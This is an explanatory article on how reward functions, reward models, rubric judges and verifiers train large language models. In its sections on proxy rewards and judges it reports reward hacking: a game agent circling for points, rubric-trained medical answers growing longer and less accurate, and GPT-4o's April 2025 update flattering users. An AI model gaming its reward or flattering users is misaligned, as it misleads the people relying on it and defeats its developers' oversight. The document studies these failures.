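# Reward functions and scaling in the training of large AI models

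## How a reward changes a language model

A reward function is a rule that assigns a number to what an AI system does. In reinforcement learning, a training procedure uses those numbers to adjust the system, making high-reward behaviour more likely and low-reward behaviour less likely. Researchers developed the method on board games, video games and simulated control problems. Since the early 2020s, AI companies have also applied it to large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) credits this stage of training with many of the most important abilities of current models, including long written reasoning and tool use.

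### From predicting text to earning reward

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For any stretch of text, it gives every possible next token a probability. To write, it draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. In pre-training, the first stage of training, developers run the model over a vast body of text. At each position, they adjust its parameters (the billions of numbers that determine its output) to make the token that actually came next a little more probable. The resulting base model can continue almost any text plausibly. But pre-training favours whatever people tend to write, so it trains the model to predict a fluent wrong proof in the training text just as it does a correct one.

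Developers then continue with post-training. Verma's practitioner's handbook, *What Broke & Why* (2026), divides this stage into imitation, training against a learned judge, and training against a program such as a set of software tests. Imitation needs no reward, because the developer supplies good answers and the model trains on them much as it trained on the web. In the other two methods, the model writes its own answers, the judge or program scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring answers more probable. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), from the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek, argued for switching from imitation to rewards because human examples cap the performance of a model that copies them. Using a reward also requires less from the developer, who needs only a way to tell good answers from bad ones.

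### One training step

The policy is the model under training, viewed as a rule that assigns a probability to each possible output. A rollout is one complete attempt at a task by the policy, including any reasoning and tool use. The grader is whatever turns a rollout into a reward.

At each step, the trainer (the software that runs the procedure) takes a prompt, such as a mathematics problem, and samples several rollouts from the policy. Sampling is random, so the rollouts differ, and some may be right and others wrong. The grader gives each one a reward. The trainer then calculates each rollout's advantage, which is its reward minus the group's average reward. Finally, it adjusts the parameters to make the tokens in rollouts with a positive advantage more probable in their contexts, and the tokens in rollouts with a negative advantage less probable.

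The average is there because a reward is hard to interpret on its own. A score of 0.6 may be poor on an easy task and excellent on a hard one. An earlier algorithm, proximal policy optimisation, trains a second network, typically about as large as the policy, to estimate the expected reward. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) replaced that network with the average reward over several rollouts on the same question, which saves much memory and computation. This method is called group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, call it the workhorse of current training on problems with checkable answers.

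GRPO also divides by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the rewards in the group spread:

normalised advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose four rollouts earn rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.25, so the plain advantages are 0.75 for the success and −0.25 for each failure. The squares of those four numbers add up to 0.75; a quarter of that is 0.1875, and its square root, the standard deviation, is 0.433. The success therefore gets 0.75 / 0.433, or about 1.73, and each failure gets about −0.58. (Some software divides by three rather than four when it computes the standard deviation, and arrives at 1.5 and −0.5. Nothing much hangs on the difference.)

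The four advantages always sum to zero, so the single success receives as much upward push as the three failures together receive downward. The advantages depend only on how rewards compare within the group, so rewards of 11, 10, 10 and 10 would produce the same advantages, as would 100, 0, 0 and 0. In the basic version of GRPO, every token in a rollout receives the same advantage. If the successful attempt spent a page on a wrong approach before recovering, the tokens on that page would also receive an advantage of 1.73.

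The change in probability can be seen in a very small policy with a single parameter, the log-odds of a correct answer. Bay and Yearick prove that for such a policy, with right-or-wrong rewards, the size of the update equals the group's standard deviation. The four rollouts above therefore give an update of 0.433. If the learning rate (the factor by which the trainer scales every adjustment) is 0.1, the log-odds rise by 0.0433, and a policy that starts at a 25% success rate moves to about 25.8%. Two successes in four would give an update of 0.5, the largest that any group can produce. In a real model, the same calculation adjusts billions of parameters at once, and an adjustment for one problem also changes the output on others.

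Training takes many small steps. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained by reinforcement learning directly from a base model, went through 10,400 steps, each with 32 questions and 16 rollouts per question, or about 5.3 million rollouts in total. To save time, the trainer generated rollouts in large batches and made 16 updates from each batch, so the policy being updated usually differed slightly from the one that had generated the rollouts. GRPO limits the effect of this mismatch by clipping. It divides a token's current probability by its probability at the time of sampling, and once the ratio passes a set limit, that sample stops moving the token's probability further. With a limit of 1.2, a successful rollout stops raising a token's probability once it has risen from 0.10 to 0.12.

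Researchers disagree about how much dividing by the standard deviation matters. Bay and Yearick argue that it changes what training optimises, because it puts extra weight on problems that the policy almost always or almost never solves. In their simulation, the hardest quarter of problems reached an average solve rate of 0.99 with the division and 0.88 without it. But the simulation gave each of 6,000 problems a separate one-parameter policy, so training on one problem could not affect performance on another. Khatri and colleagues trained a language model with 8 billion parameters and found similar performance whether they divided by the group's standard deviation, divided by the whole batch's, or did not divide at all. Their result is better evidence about real models, and it suggests that the effect is modest.

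### Groups that teach nothing

If all four rollouts fail, the rewards and their mean are all 0, so every advantage is 0 and the parameters do not change. They also do not change if all four succeed. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) points out that a policy that fails every attempt at a task therefore gets no correction, however many attempts it made.

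If a policy solves a task with probability p, a group of G rollouts will all succeed or all fail with probability p^G + (1 − p)^G. For a task with a 1% success rate, the chance that 16 attempts all fail is 0.99^16, or about 0.85, so only about 15% of groups contain a success. The other 85% use as much computation but contribute nothing to training. According to a formula in *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025), a policy needs on average 1/(p(1 − p)) − 1 attempts to produce both a success and a failure. That is 3 attempts for a task it solves half the time and about 100 for the 1% task. A single success among 16 attempts has a normalised advantage of about 3.9, which gives it a large weight in the training update.

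Unanimous groups are common in practice. Bay and Yearick used a collection of 215,608 mathematics problems, each with a record of how often a model with 8 billion parameters had solved it in 64 attempts. They calculated that 44% of groups would be unanimous with 8 rollouts each, and 32% with 16. On about 11% of the problems, the model succeeded in all 64 attempts or in none. These figures are for a fixed model. *MR-IQA-2* (2026) reports that 3,282 of 20,832 groups (15.75%) were unanimous in a live run on a model that judges image quality.

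Trainers can work around the waste by sampling until the batch contains only mixed groups, as *DAPO* (2025) proposes. The paper notes that the problem otherwise grows during training, as the policy learns to get more and more prompts right every time. When the *MR-IQA-2* team tried this method, results improved slightly, but it needed 1.87 times as many rollouts and about 40% more time for each pass through the data, and the team went back to plain GRPO. Neither approach helps with a task that the policy never solves. A reward can act only on behaviour that the policy already produces at least occasionally, and at the start of training the base model determines which behaviour that is.

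### Keeping the policy near its starting point

Thousands of small steps can take a policy a long way from where it began. The usual measure of that distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. For a trained policy P and a reference model Q,

KL(P ‖ Q) = sum over all outputs x of P(x) × ln( P(x) / Q(x) )

The divergence is the average, over outputs that the trained policy produces, of the logarithm of the ratio of each output's new probability to its old one. It is zero when the two models agree on every probability and positive otherwise. If the small policy above goes from a 25% success rate to 90%, the divergence is 0.9 × ln(0.90/0.25) + 0.1 × ln(0.10/0.75), or about 0.95. Swapping the two models changes the result to 1.19.

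A trainer can multiply this quantity by a coefficient and subtract the result from the objective, so that departing from the reference model improves the objective only when the gain in reward exceeds the penalty. *Reinforce to Learn, Elect to Reason* (2026) gives the common rationale that the penalty stabilises training and limits drift. *DeepSeekMath* gives a more specific reason, which is over-optimisation. When the reward comes from a learned model of human or expert judgement, a policy can keep gaining reward while the quality that the reward stands for declines. The penalty keeps the policy close to the kind of text it started from.

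Within each training step, GRPO clips probability ratios that compare the policy with a version of itself from a few updates earlier. This clip doesn't limit how far the policy can move over many steps. The KL penalty instead compares the policy with a fixed model, often the one from before reinforcement learning.

The strength of the penalty varies widely. *DeepSeekMath* used a coefficient of 0.04, which would give a penalty of 0.038 in the small example. DeepSeek-R1-Zero trained with a coefficient of 0.001, and the trainer replaced the reference model with the latest policy every 400 steps. Khatri and colleagues start from a version of GRPO with no KL term, which they say is in line with other large training runs. They may omit the term partly because all of their rewards came from checking answers to mathematics and programming problems, where the worry about a learned judge does not arise.

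### The reward and what the designers wanted

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (December 2016) describes an experiment with CoastRunners, a video game about a boat race. Most people would say the aim is to finish quickly and ahead of the other boats, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course. The researchers used the score as the reward, assuming it would reflect the aim of finishing. The trained boat found an isolated lagoon, where it turned in a wide circle and repeatedly knocked over three targets just after they reappeared. It scored on average 20% more than human players, despite catching fire, hitting other boats and going the wrong way round the track.

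The training worked, in that it found behaviour with a high reward, but the designers had wrongly assumed that such behaviour would also win the race. The intended objective is what the designers want from a system, in this case winning the race, and people rarely measure it directly. A proxy reward is the reward they use in training, in this case the score, which measures that objective imperfectly.

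Designers have reason to accept a proxy when it is easier to learn from. Booth, Knox and colleagues observe that a reward which exactly matches the true measure of success is often sparse, such as 1 for success and 0 for everything else, and hard to learn from, as in the 1% task. Experts therefore substitute a denser reward, which they usually find by trial and error. DeepMind (2020) treats CoastRunners as an example, in which points for targets along the way were meant to ease learning but changed the best available policy from finishing to going in circles. In OpenAI's account, the points were part of the game, not an aid that OpenAI had designed. In either case, more training would have made the agent better at going in circles.

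A benchmark score measures performance on a set of test tasks. People use it to compare systems, and it normally plays no part in the update. OpenAI had included CoastRunners in an internal benchmark for racing games that used the same game score as the reward, so the boat also scored highly as a racer on the benchmark. With language models, the reward and the benchmark score usually come from different problems. DeepSeek-R1-Zero received rewards on training problems for correct answers in the required format, while DeepSeek tracked its progress on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, where its accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

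One measure can also improve while another stalls or falls. When Khatri and colleagues trained with small batches, the success rate on held-out problems of the same kind as the training problems kept improving after scores on separate benchmarks had stalled. Verma reports a run in which the reward climbed for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell.

A model's reward and its competition score can both rise while the intended objective suffers. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's answers were hard to read and mixed English and Chinese within a single answer, but neither its reward nor the competition score measured this. For the next model, DeepSeek added a reward for the share of words in the target language, even though this slightly reduced performance.

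These numbers don't show what goal, if any, a trained model has. In the procedure above, the reward is a multiplier in an update to the parameters and need not appear in the model's input. The boat's circling would look the same if the network represented points as something to pursue, if it represented only those three targets, or if it had merely acquired a steering habit that fits the lagoon. Experiments that vary what a language model believes about its grader could test whether such models come to pursue reward itself.

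### Three choices

Developers who train a model this way must choose how to grade its answers. They can use a reward model that predicts which answers people would prefer, a program (called a verifier) that checks answers against a fixed rule, or another model that marks answers against written criteria. DeepSeek combined rules for mathematics and code with reward models for general requests.

The designer also has to choose where in the rollout to assign rewards. *DeepSeekMath* tried both a single reward at the end and a reward after each reasoning step. Rewarding each step gives different tokens in the same rollout different advantages.

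Developers also have to decide how much computation to use for reinforcement learning. Khatri and colleagues report that this stage took 100,000 hours of processor time for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, equal to 3.75% of the computation for its pre-training. They also report that OpenAI increased the computation it used for this stage more than tenfold between its reasoning model o1 and the later o3.

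## Rewards from human preferences and written criteria

No program can check whether a summary is fair or whether advice suits the person who asked for it. People can often judge such things quickly, even when they couldn't have written the answer. Developers can turn that judgement into a reward with a reward model, or with a language model that marks answers against written criteria.

### Learning a score from comparisons

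*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) set out the approach that later work on language models adopted. The researchers were training agents to play video games and control simulated robots, and they wanted some behaviours, such as a backflip, that nobody knew how to write a reward for. A person could not score everything an agent did, because the agents needed hundreds or thousands of hours of practice. Instead, contractors compared pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long, and picked the better clip, taking three to five seconds per pair. A neural network learned to predict their choices, and the agent trained on the network's predictions. Teaching the backflip took about an hour of human time.

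The network has to output one number per clip, while the data consist of choices between pairs. The Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model from 1952, connects the two. It gives every option a score and makes the probability of a choice depend only on the difference between the scores:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

If the scores are equal, the formula predicts an even split. If they differ by 1, it predicts that people will prefer the higher-scoring option 73% of the time, and if they differ by 2, it predicts 88%. Christiano and colleagues compare this with Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings gives the probability that one beats the other.

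The training loss for one comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the person's actual choice:

loss = −ln P(chosen option preferred to rejected option)

Suppose the model scores A one point above B, which gives A a 0.73 probability of being chosen. The loss is −ln 0.73, or about 0.31, if the person chose A, and −ln 0.27, or about 1.31, if the person chose B. Training then adjusts the two scores to reduce the loss, with a strength equal to the probability the model gave the rejected option. That strength is 0.27 if the person made the expected choice, A, and 0.73 if they made the surprising one, B.

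Adding 100 to every score would change none of these predictions, so the scores have no natural zero. This doesn't matter in GRPO, which subtracts the group's average reward. Careless answers are a bigger problem. When the gap between two scores is large, the formula gives the lower-scored choice almost no probability, so a single mistake by a contractor would produce a very large loss. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed a 10% chance that the person had answered at random, which caps the predicted probability of either choice at 95%.

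In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) applied the method to GPT-3, OpenAI's language model at the time. About 40 contractors, called labelers, ranked four to nine answers to each prompt. A ranking of four answers contains six pairs and one of nine contains 36, so the 33,000 prompts in the reward model's training set gave between 200,000 and 1.2 million comparisons. The researchers built the reward model from a 6-billion-parameter language model that had already trained on human-written answers. They removed its last layer, which normally produces token probabilities, and trained the rest to output one number. After training against this reward model, a policy with only 1.3 billion parameters gave answers that labelers preferred to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

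The labelers agreed with one another on 72.6% of comparisons. When Ouyang and colleagues trained reward models on some of the labelers and held out the rest, the models predicted choices with 72.4% accuracy for labelers in the training group and 69.6% for those held out. So a reward model was about as good at predicting a labeler's choice as another labeler was. Disagreement among labelers limits how accurate any reward model can be. If two labelers each pick the more popular answer with probability p, they agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², and agreement of 72.6% corresponds to a p of about 0.84. Even a model that always predicted the more popular answer would get at least 16% of labels wrong.

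### The reward inside the policy

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that a developer can skip the separate reward model. Their derivation starts from the usual objective, the reward with a KL penalty of strength β. The policy that maximises this objective has a known form: take each answer's probability under the reference model, multiply it by e^(reward/β), and rescale so that the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives

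reward = β × ln( policy probability / reference probability ) + a constant for the prompt

The constant involves a sum over every possible answer, which would take far too much computation. But Bradley–Terry uses only the difference between the rewards of two answers to the same prompt, so the constant cancels. The remaining expression depends only on the probabilities that the policy and the reference model give to the two answers, so the developer can train the policy directly on the comparisons, with the same loss as before. With β at 0.1, doubling the probability of the preferred answer and halving that of the rejected one creates a reward gap of 0.1 × ln 4, or about 0.14, which predicts a preference of only 53%. To predict 73%, the ratio between the two probabilities has to change by a factor of about 22,000. An answer's probability is a product over its tokens, so a change of 5% per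 token over 200 tokens is nearly enough.

In tests with models of up to 6 billion parameters, direct preference optimisation did at least as well as reinforcement learning with a reward model at controlling sentiment, summarising and holding short dialogues. It is also simpler and needs less computation, because the policy does not generate answers during training. However, the comparisons usually involve answers that the reference model wrote, so nobody judges the new mistakes the policy makes as it changes. Christiano and colleagues kept collecting comparisons throughout training and found that this stopped their agents from exploiting weaknesses in the learned reward.

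### Models as judges

Human comparisons cost money, and a developer who changes the aim of training has to collect new ones. Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* (2022) replaced the human labels for harmful content with a model's labels. The researchers wrote a short list of principles (the constitution), and a model used it to decide which of two answers was less harmful. Training then proceeds as it does with human comparisons. The researchers wanted a method of supervision that might still work when AI systems match or exceed human abilities. They also expected a written list to make the principles easier to see and the objective quicker to change. Their earlier assistant often evaded awkward requests, and they hoped to train one that explained its objections instead.

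A model can also grade rollouts directly during training, without a separate reward model. In the simplest version, it reads each answer and scores it from 1 to 10. *RM-R1* (2025) trains judges to write out their reasoning before giving a verdict, which uses more computation per answer. Another option is to tell the judge what to look for. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gave each training question its own rubric of 7 to 20 weighted criteria.

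They compared the approaches by training a policy with 7 billion parameters and testing it on 1,000 medical questions from HealthBench, a benchmark that physicians helped write. The policy trained on plain marks out of 10 scored 23.9%. Showing the judge a reference answer raised the score to 31.7%, and giving the judge a rubric raised it to 35.9%. Physicians' rubrics did about as well (34.8%) as rubrics that a model had written from reference answers. When the model wrote rubrics without seeing a reference answer, the score fell to 32.0%.

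HealthBench also marks answers with rubrics, so part of the gain may come from training with the same kind of marking. The rubric-trained policies improved on GPQA-Diamond, a set of multiple-choice science questions, but the relative gain over plain marks was at most 7%, compared with 31% on the full HealthBench.

### Adding up a rubric

One training question in *Rubrics as Rewards* asks how much sodium bicarbonate to give a 65-kilogram man in the first four hours for severe metabolic acidosis, a dangerous excess of acid in the blood. The reference answer uses a standard formula, which gives 780 milliequivalents (mEq), but recommends starting with only about 150 mEq because correcting the acidity too fast is also dangerous.

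Suppose the policy writes two answers. The long one gives the formula and arithmetic, reviews the patient's blood values, explains that the first dose should be partial, and recommends 400 mEq. The short one recommends 150 mEq as a cautious first step and mentions the danger of correcting too fast.

| Criterion | Weight | Long answer (400 mEq) | Short answer (150 mEq) |
|---|---|---|---|
| States and applies the formula | 5 | 5 | 0 |
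| Recommends about 150 mEq over four hours | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Explains why the first dose is partial | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Shows the calculation step by step | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Uses the patient's weight and blood values | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Interprets the base deficit | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Fault: gives the full dose without mentioning the risk | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 23 | 18 | 10 |

The scores follow a formula from Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. An answer gets the weight of every desired criterion it meets and every fault it avoids, and this total is divided by the sum of all the weights, ignoring minus signs. The long answer gets 18/23, or 0.78, and the short one 10/23, or 0.43. If both were in the same GRPO group, training would make the answer with the wrong dose more probable. The judge applied the rubric correctly, but the rubric gives 13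 points for material that only the long answer includes, so the dose would need a weight above 13 for the short answer to score higher.

Adding another fault to the list, such as "recommends far more than 150 mEq", would barely help at a weight of −1, because the long answer would still get 18/24, or 0.75. *V-Rubrics* (2026), which trains models to answer questions about images, uses a stricter rule. If the judge confirms a listed fault, the answer loses all its credit for the criteria it met and for the final answer. Under that rule the long answer would get nothing.

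A veto still requires someone to anticipate the fault. Gunjal and colleagues trained one policy with the fault criteria and one without them, and both scored 37.2% on HealthBench. They suggest that the models that wrote their rubrics were bad at predicting what would go wrong. They got their best results by showing the judge the whole rubric and asking for a single score, rather than adding up scores for each criterion with a fixed formula. The judge can then lower the score for a fault that nobody listed, but the score is harder to explain.

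### Points for less than good answers

Judges also give points that an answer has not earned. Mahmoud and colleagues checked several judges against a panel of three stronger models on medical and scientific questions. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, agreed with the panel on about 92% of criteria. GPT-4o-mini, a cheaper model, agreed on 83% of the medical criteria and 76% of the scientific ones, and most of its errors were in the policy's favour. On the scientific questions, it wrongly awarded 19.8% of criteria and wrongly refused 4.4%. Wrongly awarded points matter more in training than in ordinary marking, because training reinforces whatever earned the points.

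They then trained policies against both judges and collected 53,447 cases in which the judge awarded a point that every member of the panel refused. In 36% of them, the criterion required several things and the answer supplied only some. In 35%, the judge filled in something that the answer never stated. In the remaining 29%, it accepted a related idea or a mention of the general topic in place of the specific claim. GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these errors as GPT-OSS-120B, but in nearly the same proportions, so a better judge makes fewer errors, but apparently of the same kinds. *MetaRubric* (2026) tests directly for what it calls vacuous credit by removing from an answer the evidence that a criterion requires and checking whether the judge still awards the point.

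Medical training against the better judge, GPT-OSS-120B, produced the more worrying result. Mahmoud and colleagues asked the panel of three models to compare the trained policy's answers with those of the model it started from. When the panel had the rubric, it preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts, but without the rubric it preferred the original model on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, the trained policy gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 1.02 for overall quality.

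They trace this to the same imbalance as in the bicarbonate example. In a sample of 12,956 criteria, those that reward an answer for containing something carried 90.2% of the weight, while those that require the judge to check for errors or unwanted material carried 8.6%. During training, the share of criteria the policy met rose from 27.6% to 42.5% for the first kind and fell from 51.6% to 49.6% for the second.

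The evidence comes mainly from a 7-billion-parameter policy, with one run per setting, and the link between the weights and the decline is only a correlation. The panel also consists of models, though it agreed with human experts on single criteria about as well as they agree with each other. But the comparison with and without the rubric used the same models and answers, so a weak judge can't explain the reversal.

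### More comparisons and larger judges

Developers can try to improve imperfect judges by making them larger or training them on more data. *WorldPM* (2025), from Alibaba's Qwen team and Fudan University, trained reward models with 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters on about 15 million preferences from public forums. The models got steadily better at spotting deceptive features in an answer as data and size grew. Only the larger models improved on questions of objective knowledge, and there was no trend on subjective preferences. This fits with the disagreement among labelers, which a larger model can't resolve by learning more facts.

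Larger reward models have not always performed better. *RM-R1* notes that in InternLM2 and Skywork, two families of reward models that output only a number, versions with 7 or 8 billion parameters outperformed versions with 20 or 27 billion. Its own reward models, which reason before judging, gained more from training at 32 billion parameters than at 14 or 7 billion. The researchers call this strong support for a scaling law, but three sizes are limited evidence for one. *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* (2025) trains its models to tell the outputs of different policies apart, and reports that error declines very regularly as computation grows (the fitted curve accounts for 99% of the variation). However, that error is measured on held-out data of the same kind as the training data, so it does not directly show whether the reward models train good policies.

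Measuring that against human opinion is awkward because researchers would have to keep asking people. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) uses a reward model with 70 billion parameters in place of people. The large model labels the comparisons, smaller reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters learn from them, and the large model then scores the answers that the small ones pick. The main experiment increased the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000 by going from 2 prompts to 1,000, with 300 comparisons per prompt. A curve based on the square root of a logarithm, which flattens quickly, fitted the gains well across model sizes, levels of labelling noise and methods of optimisation. The set-up is convenient, but the large model has one consistent set of preferences, unlike a group of 40 contractors.

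*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) examines how the size of the judge affects the policy trained with it. The researchers held the policy at 4 billion parameters, varied the judge from 0.6 to 14 billion, and ranked the resulting policies on an Elo scale. With judges that give a verdict straight away, each doubling of the judge's size raised the policy's rating by about 136 points. On the usual chess scale, this means that the policy trained with the larger judge would win about 69% of comparisons. With judges that reason first, the gain was about 116 points per doubling. Policies kept improving even after the judge became larger than the policy.

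The best policy of this size came from the 14-billion-parameter judge that answered immediately, without reasoning. Among the judges that reasoned, the one with 8 billion parameters trained a slightly better policy than the one with 14 billion (1507 against 1451 at their peaks). Doubling the size of the policy added more points than doubling the size of the judge when the judge answered immediately (176 against 136), and about as many when it reasoned. These figures come from a curve fitted to 16 combinations of policy and judge, so they describe those runs better than they predict new ones.

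### Length, confidence and agreement

A reward model learns whatever predicts people's choices, even if it is unrelated to quality. If thorough answers tend to be long, and labelers prefer thorough answers, the model may learn to give longer answers higher scores. The policy can then earn reward by padding its answers, which is much easier than making them thorough. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem with flattery, tidy formatting and an authoritative tone.

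Gunjal and colleagues proposed rubrics partly because reward models tend to rely on length and formatting. But when Mahmoud and colleagues trained a medical policy with rubrics, its answers became much longer and contained more factual claims, including more false ones. The largest change they measured was in conciseness, which fell by 2.91 points out of seven, almost three times the gain in completeness.

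The evidence on confident tone is weaker. Wang and colleagues argue that people approve of an authoritative tone, that the reward model learns this preference, and that training then exaggerates it. The argument is plausible, but it leaves open how large the effect is and how often a confident wrong answer is preferred to a hesitant right one.

A well-documented case of excessive agreement with the user comes from ChatGPT, which has hundreds of millions of users. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Researchers call this behaviour sycophancy.

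The update added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI calls this signal useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but users sometimes give an answer a thumbs-up because it agrees with them. The update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

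An example with invented numbers shows how an extra signal can do this. Suppose the main reward gives an honest answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while the thumbs data give them 0.5 and 0.9. If the thumbs data make up 20% of the total, the honest answer scores higher, 0.74 to 0.66. At 40%, the flattering answer scores higher, 0.72 to 0.68, so training now favors it even though the main reward hasn't changed.

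The update did well in standard evaluations and in a trial with a small number of users. But none of the evaluations required for release measured sycophancy, and OpenAI judges such trials by thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, side-by-side preferences and usage. The trial was therefore unlikely to reveal a problem with the thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback itself. Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI relied on the favourable results and released the update, which it later called the wrong decision.

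By Sunday 27 April, something was clearly wrong. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version, a process that took about 24 hours. In its first public notice, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. It has since promised to test for sycophancy before releases, and to let concerns about behaviour block a launch even when user trials look good.

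OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains why the company's models had started to mention goblins and gremlins. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1, and mentions of the creatures increased further with later models. Nerdy, one of the personalities ChatGPT users could choose, produced only 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin". The word was therefore about 78 times as frequent in Nerdy responses as in others.

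OpenAI had trained this personality with a reward for playful language, which unintentionally also rewarded mentions of the creatures. When staff compared answers to the same task with and without the creatures, the answers that mentioned them scored higher in 76.2% of the datasets examined. During training, mentions rose at nearly the same relative rate in answers without the Nerdy instructions, where the reward did not apply. OpenAI thinks later training spread the habit further, because developers reuse a model's answers as training examples. A search of the examples for GPT-5.5 found many mentions of goblins. The company retired the personality in March 2026 and removed the reward, but GPT-5.5 was already in training, and its coding version needed an explicit instruction to leave the creatures out.

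The mentions of goblins did little harm, and they were easy to count because the word is rare. If a reward slightly favoured agreement or a confident tone, that habit would spread in the same way, but nobody could find it by searching for a word.

### Choosing between the two kinds of judge

Most of the work for a reward model comes before training, when people label comparisons. After that, scoring a response takes one pass through one network. A rubric needs no comparisons, but a language model has to read every rollout. With 16 rollouts per question and an average of 7.5 criteria, as in *Rubrics as Rewards*, the judge has to make 120 judgments for each question at every step. Developers are therefore tempted to use a cheap judge. Mahmoud and colleagues note that GPT-OSS-120B costs substantially more to run than GPT-4o-mini, which is part of the reason weak judges remain common. But a developer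 who wants to reward something new can rewrite a rubric in an afternoon.

The labelers' 73% agreement and the 92% that the best rubric judges reach aren't comparable measures of consistency, because the labelers had to decide which of two whole answers was better, while the judges had the easier task of deciding whether an answer met a criterion. Gunjal and colleagues also argue that rubrics make results depend less on which model does the judging. Depending on the judge, their policies scored between 0.250 and 0.279 with rubrics and between 0.220 and 0.254 with plain marks. Those ranges are almost equally wide, so they give the claim little support. Rubrics did raise the scores with every judge, and raised them most with the smallest one.

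A reward model will score any answer, even one quite unlike those its labelers saw, but the score may then mean very little. This is one reason optimizing hard for a learned reward can eventually make answers worse. A rubric covers only what its author listed, and a general-purpose list is of limited use. When Gunjal and colleagues used one fixed set of criteria for every question, the policy did worse than when each question had its own rubric.

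Both methods also build in somebody's preferences. Ouyang and colleagues say their reward model reflects a specific group, mostly their labelers and the researchers who instructed them, rather than human values in general. Over 96% of the prompts were in English. The labelers' choices also depended on their instructions. During training, they put helpfulness to the user first, but for the final evaluation the researchers told them to put truthfulness and harmlessness first. A rubric reflects the preferences of whoever wrote the criteria, which in *Rubrics as Rewards* was usually another language model working from a reference answer. Wang and colleagues point out that the judge then adds its own blind spots. Outsiders can read a published rubric and object to a line in it, which they cannot do with the parameters of a reward model.

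## Rewards from checking the answer

For some tasks, a program called a verifier can check an answer by comparing it with a known result or trying it out, so a developer doesn't need a reward model or rubric judge to estimate how good the answer is. The verifier's score, usually 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, is called a verifiable reward. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies of verifier errors, traces the name "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" to the training recipe for the model Tülu 3 and credits DeepSeek-R1 with making the method popular.

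### Four ways to check

The simplest verifier is a program that compares the policy's final answer with an answer key. The policy is prompted to put its answer in a box, and the program extracts the contents and converts them to a standard form before comparing them.

For code, the verifier runs unit tests, which feed the code fixed inputs and compare its outputs with the correct ones. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, the official tests for more than 7,000 of its contest problems were not public, so DeepSeek had an earlier model write scripts that generate test inputs. DeepSeek then discarded any tests that known correct solutions failed, and from the rest chose tests that known incorrect solutions failed.

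A mathematical proof has no single answer to match, but a person or a model can write it in a formal language such as Lean. Lean's kernel, a small program, then checks that every step follows from the axioms and the earlier steps.

For a task on a computer, a script can inspect the state that the agent leaves behind. If the instruction was to move a meeting to Thursday, the script looks up the meeting in the calendar's database and gives a reward of 1 if the date is right. The reward doesn't depend on how the agent moved the meeting or what else it changed, unless the script also checks for those things.

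### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

DeepSeek-R1-Zero was prompted to write its reasoning between one pair of tags and its answer between another. The reward in *DeepSeek-R1* gave equal weight to accuracy and format. The accuracy reward depended on whether the answer matched the key or the code passed its tests. The format reward depended on whether the reasoning was inside its tags, and neither reward depended on the content of the reasoning.

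Suppose accuracy and format are each worth one point. A correct answer with tags gets 2 points. Early in training, a wrong answer with tags can tie with a correct answer without them, since each gets 1. Once every rollout uses the tags, they all get the same format point, which cancels out when GRPO subtracts the group's average, so only accuracy affects the update.

DeepSeek did not use a learned reward model for these problems because a policy tends to exploit such a model's weaknesses during a long training run, and because retraining the reward model would take a lot of computation and complicate the system. The first problem arose when DeepSeek trained the successor, DeepSeek-R1. With a reward model for helpfulness, the reward kept rising while performance on Codeforces, a programming contest site, fell. DeepSeek therefore used preference rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps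 in the final training stage.

With the rule-based reward, the model's accuracy on the AIME competition was 77.9% for single attempts and 86.7% when DeepSeek took the most common answer from several attempts. On the hardest of the five levels in MATH, a set of competition problems, accuracy rose from about 55% to 90%.

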